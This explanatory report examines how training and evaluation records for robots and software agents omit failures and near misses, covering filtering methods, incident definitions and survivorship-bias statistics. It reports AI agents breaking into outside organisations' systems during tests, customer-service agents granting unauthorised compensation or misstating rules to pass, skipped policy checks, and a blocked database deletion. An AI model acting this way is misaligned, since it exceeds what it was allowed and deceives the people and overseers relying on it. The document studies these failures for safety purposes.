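# The missing record of failures and near misses in data used to train AI agents

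## How AI agents learn from recorded behaviour

An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal through a series of actions, choosing each one based on the result of the last. Some agents are robots, and others are language models that run programs, edit files and browse websites. Both learn much of what they do from records of earlier behaviour, which contain far fewer failures than people and machines produce.

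In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a person uses a hand controller to steer a robot arm and hang a mug on a rack. On the first try, the handle slips off the peg. On the second, the mug twists in the gripper and slips again. The operator marks both attempts as failed, puts the mug back, succeeds on the third try and saves only that one for training. The saved file shows the mug approaching the peg at a good angle and staying on it, with no indication that the job took three tries. A robot trained on this file gets no examples of the angle from which the handle slid off, the mug turning in a loose grip, or what a person does after either problem.

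It is not unusual for an operator to slip twice before succeeding at a delicate task. *FOMI* (2026), which presents a device for teaching robots tasks that depend on touch, reports successful and failed attempts by three operators, who each worked three ten-minute sessions per device. When picking up a fragile chip with GELLO, an existing remote-control device, the operators succeeded 58 times and failed 70 times. With a virtual-reality controller, they succeeded twice and failed 92 times. These counts leave out smaller slips, because an attempt counted as failed only if the operator needed more than two retries or could no longer retry, for instance because the chip had broken.

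Researchers usually record robot demonstrations by teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a large public collection of these demonstrations. Over twelve months, fifty people used virtual-reality controllers to move identical robot arms through everyday tasks in 52 buildings. The system logged the commands sent to the arm fifteen times a second, alongside video from three cameras.

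A trajectory is the step-by-step record of what an agent observed and did in one attempt. A demonstration is a trajectory that a human or another expert produces for a learner to imitate. The learner ends up with a policy, which is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose an action from what it observes. A rollout is a trajectory that the trained policy produces when it acts by itself. *ImaginationPolicy* (2025) reports 100 rollouts on the mug task, of which 91 ended with the mug on the rack.

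Some errors remain in successful trajectories. In the teleoperation study in *Holosoma-Tracker* (2026), the operator of a humanoid robot may grasp an object again after a miss or a slip and continue the attempt. The saved file then contains a recovery, the part of a trajectory in which the agent or its operator notices an error and corrects it before the attempt ends. If the robot stumbles, however, the operator must stop immediately and record a failure, even if the robot regains its balance.

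### From a record to a policy

The simplest way to turn trajectories into a policy is behaviour cloning: supervised training to reproduce the recorded actions. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) calls it the backbone of modern learning for robot manipulation. Each moment of each demonstration becomes a worked example, pairing what the robot observed with what the operator did. For policies that assign probabilities to actions, as *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, explains, training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions:

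loss = −Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ, g)

Here oₜ is the observation at step t, aₜ is the action the demonstrator took, g is the task instruction, and π(aₜ | oₜ, g) is the probability the policy gives to that action. The sum runs over every step of every demonstration. A low loss means that the policy gives the recorded actions high probability.

A situation that appears in no demonstration adds no term to the formula's sum, so training gives the policy no direct guidance about it. But the formula also doesn't include the outcome of a demonstration. If a failed attempt enters the data as an ordinary demonstration, training pushes the policy toward its bad actions just as strongly as it would toward good ones.

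In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, developers sample many runs from a model, keep those that pass a check of the final result, and train on them. *FailForge* (2026) also calls this "filtered behavior cloning", which is apt because the loss is the same as in behaviour cloning, with a weight of one on every run that passes and zero on every run that fails.

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a typical use of recorded behaviour. The researchers ran an open-weight language model ten times on each of a set of programming tasks and kept the 6,548 runs whose code changes passed the tests. One round of training on these runs raised the model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of repairing real software, from about 11% to about 20%. They also excluded from the loss any step that had triggered a formatting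 error, so training left out some mistakes even from successful runs.

In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its policy to make actions that lead to higher reward more likely and those that lead to lower reward less likely. The agent can therefore learn directly from its failures. In a common group-based version, the agent attempts the same task several times and the training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Many versions then rescale these numbers. The update makes the policy less likely to repeat what it did in the failed attempts.

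If all eight fail or all eight succeed, however, every score is zero and the policy learns nothing from the comparison. *FailForge* notes that some methods filter out the groups in which every attempt fails. Reinforcement learning thus uses failures on tasks that the agent sometimes completes, but may get nothing from tasks it always fails.

Developers often combine these methods. In the programming study above, rejection-sampling fine-tuning served as a warm-up for reinforcement learning.

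### The agents and their records

The robots discussed here mostly run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot training data, developers typically start with a model that already relates images to text and extend it to control a robot. Some VLAs produce movements as a string of discrete symbols, much as a language model produces words. Others generate continuous motion, which is better suited to fine or fast work. Both kinds learn mainly from recorded robot actions.

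Language-model agents act through software tools. The model writes some reasoning and a command, a surrounding program (the harness) executes the command and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model stops. The agent's trajectory is a transcript that includes its messages, tool calls and any recorded reasoning.

Ye and colleagues point out that every hour of real-robot data needs hardware, an operator and somebody to reset the scene. A software agent needs only computing power, and a developer can start dozens of runs at once. A robotics team may therefore throw away a failure that took real labour to produce, while a software team may discard tens of thousands that nobody has read.

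Four kinds of record matter for training AI agents and for judging how dangerous they are. Demonstrations and training runs have the most influence on an agent's policy. Training runs are the trajectories that the agent, or a teacher model, generates during training. Evaluation and usage logs record what an agent did when its developers tested it or customers used it. Incident reports describe events in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it, although reporting schemes differ on exactly what counts. Developers can train agents on these logs and reports, but people also use them to assess the danger an agent poses.

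Incident reports can come from evaluation logs, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) did. The company, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed, so without the review there might have been no report.

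### Four ways a failure can be missing

A failure is roughly an attempt that misses its goal or breaks a rule on the way, and a near miss is one that ended well but could easily have ended badly. Either can be missing from these records for four reasons: it never happened during collection, it happened but nobody recorded it, somebody recorded it and then discarded it, or it is still in the archive but nobody has labelled or found it. Each reason calls for a different remedy.

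The failures that never happen during data collection are mostly ones the trained agent makes later. A skilled operator closes the gripper squarely on the mug in every demonstration. If the trained policy closes it slightly off-centre, the mug hangs askew and the camera shows a view that no demonstration contains. The policy's next action is then partly a guess, which can take it further from the situations in its training data. *Physical AI* uses a misaligned grasp to illustrate this problem, and concludes that a policy can imitate its demonstrations closely and still fail when it runs. Better archiving cannot recover failures that never happened, so data collectors have to create these situations deliberately. The collection protocol in *mimic-one* (2025), a study of robot hands, does this by placing the robot and its workspace in a failure state before some recordings begin.

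The DROID guide for operators describes a "Practice" button, which lets a person run through a task without saving the data. Operators may use it however they see fit. The feature is sensible, and presumably a good share of an operator's early mistakes happen in these sessions, but nobody can count or study them afterwards.

Recorded episodes can be discarded one at a time with a keystroke, or in bulk. Hugging Face's *Cheat sheet* for LeRobot, a widely available software package for robot learning, explains that during a recording session the right arrow key saves an episode and the left arrow key deletes it so that the operator can retry. Deleting an episode this way leaves almost no trace that it was recorded.

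Projects that filter runs in bulk tend to report enough numbers to estimate how many they discarded. *Marathoner* (2026), a project on very long computer tasks, ran the language model Kimi K3 on 53,000 tasks in each of three harnesses and kept only the runs whose results passed every test. It kept 40,820. At least one attempt per task in each harness makes at least 159,000 runs, so at least 74% did not reach the training set. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts the discarded share at about 61% for SWE-smith, a dataset of programming runs.

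The DROID team kept its failures but hardly labelled them. Khazatsky and colleagues released roughly 16,000 unsuccessful trajectories along with the 76,000 successful ones, although they did not count the failures towards the dataset's size. The operator's mark records that an attempt failed, but not why. The team later added fuller written descriptions for 75,000 successful episodes. A 2026 conversion of DROID by the chip maker NVIDIA lists 53,086 distinct task labels for 57,639 successes, but only 52 for 14,268 failures. This probably means that most of the failures lack a description of what the robot was supposed to do, which makes them hard to use for a policy that takes written instructions.

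A stored record of a failure can also go unrecognised. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, that had gone unnoticed in its stored transcripts until August. The search for its July report had missed the incident.

### The claim and the objection

The central claim in this field is that agents learn less well when their training data contains few failures. Ye and colleagues write that most robot datasets remain strongly biased towards successful expert demonstrations, and that researchers frequently discard failed and near-failed trajectories or label them only coarsely. They argue that a policy trained on such data may know how to do a task when all goes well, yet have little basis for recognising an approaching failure, working out its cause or recovering from it. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (Park, Yoon and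 colleagues, 2025) argues that unstable grasps and collisions, which developers typically discard as noise, reveal where a policy is fragile. *FailForge* reports that most training pipelines for programming agents also discard failures. The claim extends to estimates of risk, because anyone who judges an agent from records with the failures removed is open to survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that passed a filter.

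The opposing view is that discarding failures is sound practice, because an imitator copies whatever behaviour it is given. *CARF* (2026), a study of robot learning from failures, found that adding all failed trajectories to the imitation data consistently gave worse results than training on successes alone, and attributed this to the mixed and conflicting behaviour in the failures. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing the lowest-quality demonstrations significantly improved a policy, though a low-quality demonstration is not necessarily a failed one. Outside robotics, *EvoCUA* (2026) describes an agent for operating computers whose fine-tuning stage uses only successful runs, from which a second model removes redundant steps.

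The two sides sometimes have different uses for failures in mind. The *CARF* comparison concerns failures treated in training as demonstrations to copy. Park and colleagues instead use failures to train a planner that estimates, before the robot moves, whether a proposed sequence of steps will succeed. A developer can accept the *CARF* result and still want failures for a purpose like this, if they are informative enough to justify the cost of keeping and labelling them.

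## What counts as a failure and what counts as a near miss

An agent can fail by outcome, when it does not reach its goal, or by constraint, when it breaks a rule about how it may reach the goal. A robot that leaves a plate on the counter instead of in the cabinet has failed by outcome. If it puts the plate in the cabinet but knocks a glass to the floor on the way, it has failed by constraint. For software agents, the constraints are often rules the operator has written, such as the conditions for a refund. A filter that checks only the final result of a training run misses failures by constraint unless the check includes the constraint.

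### Task success and safety

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCasa*, counted how often task success and safety come apart. They ran GR00T N1.5, a VLA, 600 times in simulated kitchens, with a hundred attempts at each of six tasks, such as moving an object from the counter to a cabinet. The simulator's own check decided whether an attempt had succeeded. Two annotators divided the videos between them and judged whether the robot had done anything physically unsafe, which usually meant dropping an object or colliding with one. The researchers set aside 80 attempts that the annotators had marked for review, some because the contact was very light and others because one attempt contained several unsafe events. The remaining 520 divide as follows:

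| | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task done | 358 | 41 | 399 |
| Task not done | 79 | 42 | 121 |
| Total | 437 | 83 | 520 |

Failed attempts were more often unsafe (35%) than successful ones (10%), but far fewer attempts failed than succeeded. A filter that kept only the successes would therefore keep 41 of the 83 unsafe attempts. It would also discard 79 attempts in which the robot failed without any unsafe event.

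Some unsafe successes are luck, such as when the gripper opens too early and the object happens to land in the right place. In others, the robot bumps into something nearby and carries on.

The counts are uncertain for two reasons. First, each annotator worked alone on three of the six tasks, so nobody knows how often two annotators would have agreed. Second, the unsafe share of all 600 attempts is between 14% and 27%, depending on how many of the 80 excluded attempts were unsafe.

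Other benchmarks also find unsafe successes, at very different rates. In *MANIGUARD* (2026), between 6% and 21% of each fine-tuned policy's successful rollouts broke a formal safety specification. In *SafeStage* (2026), whose scenarios were built to test safety, the figure was 71%. A small trial on a real robot arm in *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) found four unsafe successes out of 26. Much of this spread probably comes from differences in the scenarios and in what researchers count as unsafe. *SafeVLA-Bench* reports that its violation rates depend on its thresholds, although small changes to them leave the ranking of policies largely stable.

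*SafeManip* (2026) compares successes and failures by counting violations per safety-relevant situation instead of per attempt, since a failing robot may run into more such situations. Even on this measure, failed attempts were about 1.7 to 7 times as risky as successful ones, but the risk in successful attempts never fell to zero.

Software agents also reach their goals by forbidden means. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls these cases "corrupt success". In an airline customer-service test, an automated judge flagged 32 GPT-5 runs that had earned full marks for the outcome, and the researchers reviewed them and confirmed 30. In some, the agent offered compensation it had no authority to give, and in others it told the customer something false about the cancellation rules.

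### Poor successes, recoveries and false successes

Some attempts are hard to place in this table. A poor-quality success reaches the goal and breaks no rule, but takes a route that nobody would want an agent to copy. For example, a computer-use agent might open the wrong menu, close it, and then find the right one. A developer may want to cut those steps, as the EvoCUA team did with redundant steps in its training runs. But the same steps can also show an agent recovering from a mistake, and cutting them would presumably also remove the example of noticing an error.

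Projects also label recoveries differently. Kim and colleagues class an attempt as an unsafe success if the gripper hits the object before grasping it, even if the robot then places it correctly. Under the humanoid-robot protocol described earlier, a stumble counts as a failure even if the robot regains its balance, but the operator may continue after a missed grasp. Failure rates from two such projects are therefore hard to compare.

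A false success is a failed attempt recorded as a success. It differs from an unsafe success, in which the robot did complete the task. False successes are particularly harmful in training data because they pass the filter meant to keep only successful attempts. Even simulators produce wrong labels. In some of the 80 attempts that Kim and colleagues set aside, the built-in success check did not match what the annotators saw.

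*How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) tested in simulation how easily a later check can find these errors. A scripted controller moved a two-armed robot, which either passed a cube from one arm to the other or inserted a peg into a socket. Bedi shifted and turned the objects slightly and varied their friction, so that some attempts went wrong for physical reasons. A crude check of the joint readings then labeled each attempt a success or a failure, much as a real robot's software might. The simulator's record of where the object ended up showed whether the attempt had actually succeeded.

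Bedi kept 500 declared successes for each task, of which 238 cube transfers and 159 peg insertions were false. Those rates reflect the deliberate disturbances and the loose check, so they don't show how common false successes are in ordinary datasets. The number of false successes that two detectors caught in a held-out test is more useful. One used only the velocities of the arm joints, and the other used the object's position and size in the final camera image.

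| False successes caught | Joint data | Camera image |
|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | 97% | 99% |
| Peg insertion | 65% | 94% |

A failed transfer changes the weight an arm carries, which shows in its motion. A badly seated peg is harder to detect from the joints. On the peg task, the joint detector missed a third of the failures and rejected about 19% of the successes, so anyone cleaning a dataset with it would lose good data and keep some of the bad.

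Bedi regards even the joint-data results as optimistic upper bounds. They relied on velocity differences of around one part in a thousand, which sensor noise on a real robot would probably hide. The scripted controller also steered towards the peg's true position, so its movements carried information that another policy's might not. So a robotics team that stores joint readings but no images may be unable to find its false successes later.

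### Definitions of a near miss

A near miss is an attempt that ended without harm or violation but could foreseeably have ended with one. Official and academic definitions agree that the outcome could have been worse, but differ on what must have been close to happening and what may have prevented it.

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency defined incidents and near misses in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. This voluntary guidance is for organisations that train or evaluate "super intelligence (SI) agents", its term for AI systems that act autonomously through tools. An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An "SI control near-miss" is an occurrence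 that did not become such an incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

Under this definition, an incident doesn't have to cause harm. An agent that breaks out of its test environment has caused an incident even if it affects nothing outside it, so a near miss has to stop short of the breakout. The guidance also treats an action as instructed if an attacker prompted it. The definition therefore excludes cases where an agent obeys a malicious command hidden in a web page, however close the agent comes to doing damage.

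The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, instead defines incidents by harm. Its official definitions, in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), reserve "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Hazards include near misses, but also dangerous conditions that have not yet produced any event.

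The OECD's experts originally distinguished near misses from hazards. *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that fails to stop at an intersection but hurts nobody. An early draft classed this as a near miss and a car on sale with known defects as a hazard. The experts later merged the two categories because they found it difficult to determine objectively when an event had come close to causing harm. As a result, a count of hazards no longer shows how many were near misses.

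In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) distinguish events that caused harm from near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Their working definition of an incident covers both. They classify dangerous conditions separately, as "issues". The longer version of the article (2025) adds that circumstances beyond the system's control usually prevent the harm in a near miss. Its example is a political deepfake that social media platforms remove before it spreads.

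The US agencies would thus call an agent that breaks out of its test environment and touches nothing an incident, the OECD would call it a hazard, and Wei and Heim would call it a near miss, assuming that it could have done harm. Public collections of cases also differ. The AI Incident Database accepts "near harm" events as incidents, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) cites the database's entry on Uber's autonomous cars running red lights. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the boundary between incident and near miss among the field's unsolved problems. The boundary has legal consequences where a duty to report depends on the wording.

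### A near miss as a missing check

None of these definitions is precise enough for a program to apply to thousands of transcripts. *Near-Miss*, an IBM Research study (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026), offers a definition that is precise enough for agents that work under written business rules.

The main example is a customer who asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The customer gives the reservation number and says they booked it that morning. The airline allows cancellation with a refund within 24 hours of booking, so the agent should look up the reservation and check the date. In several test runs, agents cancelled without looking it up. The customer was telling the truth, so the airline's final database was correct. The usual test compares only the final database with the expected one, so these runs would pass.

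The definition concerns tool calls that change the stored data, such as a cancellation. Each of these has guard code, a short program that checks whether the airline's policy allows the call. The guard code needs certain facts, and the agent can often obtain the same fact through several different read-only calls. In simplified form:

near miss(c) = true if, for at least one fact that the guard code for call c needs, no call that supplies this fact comes before c

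In the cancellation example, the missing fact is the time of booking. The agent could get it from the reservation details, a timestamp tool or a list of all the customer's reservations. Any one of these calls before the cancellation would make the expression false. The customer's statement does not count as a source.

To find near misses, the researchers use an existing tool called ToolGuard, which turns a written policy into guard code in advance. The detector then goes through a stored transcript as follows:

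1. It finds a state-changing call and runs the matching guard code with the same arguments.
2. When the guard code reaches a read-only call, the detector searches the earlier part of the transcript for that call or an equivalent one.
3. If it finds neither, it marks the state-changing call as a near miss.

The hard part is recognising equivalent calls. Rabinovich and colleagues had language models write the search code, then compared its results with about 400 runs that one researcher had labelled by hand. Code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched the labels perfectly. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex also caught every near miss, but more than half of the runs it flagged contained none, because it failed to detect look-ups that were in the transcript. It found near misses in 17% to 20% of runs, when the true figure was 7%. Any published near-miss rate of this kind therefore needs to be checked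 against human labels.

In the main experiment, six language models each attempted the same 50 airline tasks four times, for 200 runs per model. A run counted as a near miss only if it also ended in the correct final state. Near misses made up between 8% (Qwen2.5-72b) and 17% (GPT-5 chat) of runs that contained a state-changing call.

The study also describes this range as a share of successful runs, but the denominator includes failed runs, so the range understates how common near misses are among successes. Qwen2.5-72b succeeded in only about 78 of its 200 runs but made state-changing calls in 144. Its roughly 12 near misses are therefore at least 15% of its successes.

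Agents most often failed to check whether a new flight was still available before they moved a passenger to it. The six models showed no clear relationship between how often a model broke the policy outright and how often it had a near miss. Six models are too few to settle the matter, but the result does not support using near misses as a stand-in for violations. The study also covers only one set of airline rules, and most of the models now have successors.

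### Hard cases

Three cases show where the definitions part ways. In the first, a lucky guess, the airline agent cancels without checking and the customer turns out to be honest. In another, a safeguard blocks the harm: an agent looks up what a customer database contains and orders its deletion, but the permission system refuses. The last is a quick repair, in which an agent cancels the wrong person's flight and restores it a second later, before anyone else takes the seat. The wording of the definitions suggests these verdicts:

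| | Lucky guess | Blocked deletion | Quick repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Depends on whether the lapse is "significant" | Near miss, unless an attacker prompted it | Incident if "significant", despite the repair |
| Perset and Aranda (OECD) | Hazard | Hazard | Hazard, if no harm occurred |
| Wei and Heim | Near miss | Near miss | Probably a near miss |
| Rabinovich and colleagues | Near miss | Not a near miss if the agent made every required look-up | Near miss only if a look-up was missing |

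The lucky guess may not be a near miss at all. If the policy requires the agent to check the date, skipping the check is a violation, and the run is a failure by constraint. *Beyond Task Completion* takes this view, listing a missing required check as a policy violation. Rabinovich and colleagues call the same behaviour a near miss because the cancellation itself was permissible. A team could therefore reclassify a sizeable share of its runs just by switching definitions.

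Opinions differ most about the blocked deletion. The OECD's early draft counted an event as a near miss only if luck prevented the harm, which would exclude anything that a safety measure stopped. Article 6 of the EU's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law, expressly includes events that were "successfully prevented from materialising". There is a reasonable case for excluding them. A refusal by the permission system shows that the protection works, and a busy system may issue so many refusals that the rare events in which only luck prevented harm become hard to find.

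However, excluding blocked attempts looks like a mistake when judging the agent. The agent chose to delete the database, and presumably would have done so with the safeguard switched off. Anyone who wants to train that behaviour away, or estimate what the agent would do under weaker protection, needs the blocked attempts. Someone estimating how often the whole system causes harm can reasonably count them separately. A record that notes what stopped the harm would serve both purposes.

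The quick repair is hard to classify because the agent itself prevented the harm. A developer may well want to keep the repair in the training data as a skill, but the original error is something the agent should avoid, and a single label for the whole run can't record both. The formal test in *Near-Miss* avoids part of this problem because it applies to each call separately. It counts only look-ups made before the call, so looking after a cancellation doesn't make up for failing to look first.

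### What would have happened

Most of these definitions depend on a claim about what could have happened but didn't. To call the self-driving car's missed stop a near miss, someone has to consider who else might have been at the intersection. Almost any event qualifies if the imagined conditions can differ enough from the real ones. The glossary of *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) counts as a near miss an unplanned event that caused no loss but could have done so "under different conditions or in a different environment", and it doesn't limit how different they may be.

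The US guidance is narrower because the risk must be imminent or reasonably foreseeable, but two careful reviewers could still disagree about whether the same transcript shows a near miss. Under the guidance, organisations are asked to set their own indicators and criteria for near misses, which makes counts more consistent within a company than between companies.

Often the missing information is about the world outside the transcript. Rabinovich and colleagues describe a clinic's booking agent that gives discounts to Gold members. When a customer claimed to be one, nearly all the models they tried accepted the claim without checking it. The danger depends on how many customers lie and how much the discounts cost, and the transcript includes neither figure. If customers are honest, skipping the check is harmless and even saves time, but it could become expensive once people learn that the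 agent doesn't check.

One solution is to define reportable events by something observable. The test for a missing look-up does this, since it can be applied using only the transcript, without guessing about the customer. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes similar rules in older industries. US biosafety rules count any escape of an organism from containment, such as a spill, even if nobody came close to falling ill. US nuclear rules cover events that could have caused a fault in the backup system for removing residual heat, even if the plant never needed that system. The nuclear rule still requires a judgment about what could have happened, but only to one piece of equipment that engineers understand well.

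Observable criteria also misclassify some cases. The look-up test flags an agent that skipped a check when nothing could have gone wrong. It also clears an agent that retrieved the booking date, ignored it and happened to be right. Someone has to write the guard code beforehand, so it covers only dangers that the policy's writers thought of.

Simulation can answer some of these questions directly, because researchers can replay an attempt with one detail changed. Kim and colleagues did something similar to build their training set. They took safe, successful demonstrations and made the gripper open earlier, while it was carrying the object, so that the object fell. The same method could measure how narrow a success was by finding the smallest change that causes a drop, but they do not report such a measurement. Researchers also cannot exactly replay an attempt recorded on a real robot.

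## What can and cannot be learned from a record of successes

A team that has kept records of only its successful attempts can sometimes estimate how often it failed, if it knows a few facts that those records do not contain. The best-known example is from the Second World War, when the statistician Abraham Wald used the damage on returning planes to estimate how vulnerable aircraft were to enemy fire.

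### Wald's aircraft problem

In the popular version of the story, American commanders noticed that returning bombers had many holes in the fuselage and few around the engines, so they planned to armour the fuselage. Wald told them to protect the engines instead, because the planes with badly damaged engines had not come back, and they took his advice.

Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, compared this story with the surviving documents and found very little evidence for its best parts. Wald belonged to the Statistical Research Group, a wartime team of statisticians and economists at Columbia University. His memoranda on the subject survive, and a colleague, W. Allen Wallis, briefly mentioned the group's work on aircraft in a memoir. Casselman's postscript adds a later note in which Wallis recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most holes and that Wald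 had reasoned otherwise. This note supports the central idea, but Casselman cites no source for the scene with the commanders or for what they did next.

The memoranda are reprinted in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), and their worked examples use hypothetical data. Casselman's claim that Wald gave the military no advice is almost true, but Wald does remark near the end that results of this kind can guide the placement of armour. According to CNA, the research organisation that published the reprint, analysts later used the method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

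One example has 400 planes. Of these, 240 return without a hit, 119 return with between one and four hits, and 41 do not return. If enemy fire caused every loss, 160 planes must have taken at least one hit. Wald assumed that every hit was equally dangerous, however many the plane had already taken, and that no plane took more than four. Let q be the chance that a plane survives a hit. The 68 planes that came back with one hit are then the surviving fraction q of a larger group, so 68/q planes took exactly one hit. By the same reasoning, 29/q² planes took two, 12/q³ took three and 10/q⁴ took four. Together they must make up the 160:

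68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

The solution is roughly q = 0.85, so a hit brings a plane down about 15% of the time. This estimate is fairly rough even if the assumptions hold. In a similar example with 500 planes and 25 losses, Wald's 95% limits for this probability are about 9% and 20%.

To compare parts of the plane, Wald also needed to know where the enemy's shots landed. He took each part's share of the exposed area as the chance that a shot would hit it. The engines make up 27% of the area but have only 19% of the holes, so some planes with engine hits must be missing. The chance of surviving an engine hit is 0.85 × 0.193/0.269, or 61%.

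| | Share of area | Share of holes on returning planes | Chance that a hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 19% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 39% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Other parts | 23% | 27% | 2% |

Raw counts of holes can be misleading. In a larger example that separates three types of ammunition, the returning planes have 399 holes. Only seven are from cannon shells in the engines, and only seven are from machine-gun bullets in the forward fuselage, where the pilots sit. These are the two smallest counts, but these two kinds of hit are the most dangerous. A cannon hit to an engine brings a plane down 53% of the time, and a machine-gun hit to the forward fuselage does so 19% of the time.

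Wald could do this only because he knew how many planes had set out and could estimate where shots would land. To show that the holes alone are not enough, he imagined a plane with two parts, where the returning planes have holes only in the first. They would look the same whether no shot ever hit the second part or every shot that hit it was fatal. To tell these cases apart, Wald suggested firing dummy bullets to measure where shots land.

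A record of successes has survivorship bias, which means that data are missing for reasons tied to the outcome. If a robot team deletes its recordings of failures, the success rate in the remaining files is 100%, however often the robot failed. Had a disk fault wiped a random tenth of the recordings instead, the success rate in the rest would still be about right.

### What a success filter does to the data

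The same arithmetic applies to an agent's training data. Suppose that whoever produced the data, a person or an earlier policy, chose action a in situation s with probability m(a|s). If the team keeps only the attempts that succeeded, Bayes' rule gives the share of the kept data in which action a appears:

kept share of a in s = m(a|s) × P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

The denominator is the average success rate in that situation across all the actions tried. Actions with a success rate above this average become more common in the kept data, and those below it become rarer. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) derives this formula for training on successes alone, which the paper calls success conditioning. Wald's relation between shots and holes has the same form, with area in place of m(a|s) and survival in place of success.

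A hypothetical robot can pick up a mug by the handle, which works 95% of the time, or by the rim, which works 70% of the time. It tries each grasp 500 times. A filter that keeps only successes leaves 475 handle grasps and 350 rim grasps. The rim grasp therefore makes up 42% of the kept data, and every example of it is a success.

A policy that copied all 1,000 attempts would use the rim half the time and succeed 82.5% of the time. One that exactly copied the 825 kept attempts would use the rim 42% of the time and succeed 84.4% of the time. The team gets this improvement without explaining any failure or noticing that there are two grasps.

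The strongest argument for filtering out failures is that exact imitation of the successes never makes a policy less successful than the behaviour that produced the data. Russo (2026) proves this in general in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. Plain behaviour cloning ignores outcomes, so adding the failures back would only make the policy choose less successful actions more often. A team that plans only to imitate its data should therefore filter it.

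The improvement is often small, however. For a task with a single decision, Russo's result gives its exact size:

relative gain = (standard deviation of the actions' success rates / average success rate)²

For the mug, the relative increase is (0.125/0.825)², or about 2.3%, which raises the success rate from 82.5% to 84.4%. In Russo's own example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. One round of filtering raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the improvement that always choosing the better action would bring.

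A team can repeat the process by collecting new attempts with the improved policy and filtering again. In the mug example, exact imitation would give these results:

| Rounds of filtering | Rim grasps chosen | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 82.5% |
| 1 | 42% | 84.4% |
| 2 | 35% | 86.2% |
| 5 | 18% | 90.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 93.9% |

Brun and Sun prove that, under fairly broad conditions, the process eventually reaches the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy tried. If nobody picked up the mug from below, m(a|s) is zero for that grasp and stays zero in every round. Their proof assumes exact updates, whereas a real team trains a neural network on a limited number of attempts.

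The guarantee of improvement holds only if the success check measures what the team wants. Russo gives an example with 100 options. One reliably scores about 0.9 out of 1, while the other 99 average 0.5 but are volatile, often scoring near 0 or 1. A moderately high pass mark favours the reliable option and speeds up learning. If the pass mark is too high, the filter favours volatile options that occasionally score close to 1, and the policy gets worse. A team that keeps only its best runs could make this mistake. The "corrupt successes" of customer-service agents are a related problem. If skipping a required check makes a run more likely to pass the final test, filtering makes skipping more common.

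Successful attempts also owe something to luck, which a learner cannot copy. In the kept data, every rim grasp is followed by a firm hold, partly because some of those mugs happened to be dry or light. Russo points out that this problem disappears when actions have fully predictable results, as when a language model adds a word to a text. It presumably returns when the model operates websites that change or runs tests that pass only some of the time.

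### What the kept attempts cannot show

Someone who sees only the 825 kept attempts has no way of knowing that the rim grasp is riskier. It does not even help much to know that there were 1,000 attempts in total, because very different histories leave the same 475 handle grasps and 350 rim grasps:

| Handle attempts | Handle success rate | Rim attempts | Rim success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 500 | 70% |
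| 576 | 82.5% | 424 | 82.5% |
| 650 | 73% | 350 | 100% |

In the last row, the rim is the better choice.

The total does set a lower limit on each grasp's success rate. At worst for the rim, all 175 failures were rim grasps, so its success rate was at least 350 out of 525, or 67%. The handle's was likewise at least 475 out of 650, or 73%. Wald found a similar lower limit for planes when nobody knows where the shots landed, by assuming that every part except the one in question was invulnerable.

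A count of how often the robot tried each grasp would remove the ambiguity. If it tried each one 500 times, the success rates are 95% and 70%, and the team could program the robot to use the handle every time. That would raise the overall success rate to 95%, a better result than ten rounds of filtering. The team would not need to store videos of failures, only to log each attempt before deleting its video. No such log exists for the DROID operators' unsaved practice runs.

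But a count cannot show what the failures were like. Some of the 150 failed rim grasps may have ended with the mug back on the table, and others with a broken mug. A count also cannot show what an approaching slip looks like, which a robot would need to learn in order to stop in time. To learn these things, the team needs the original recordings or new ones.

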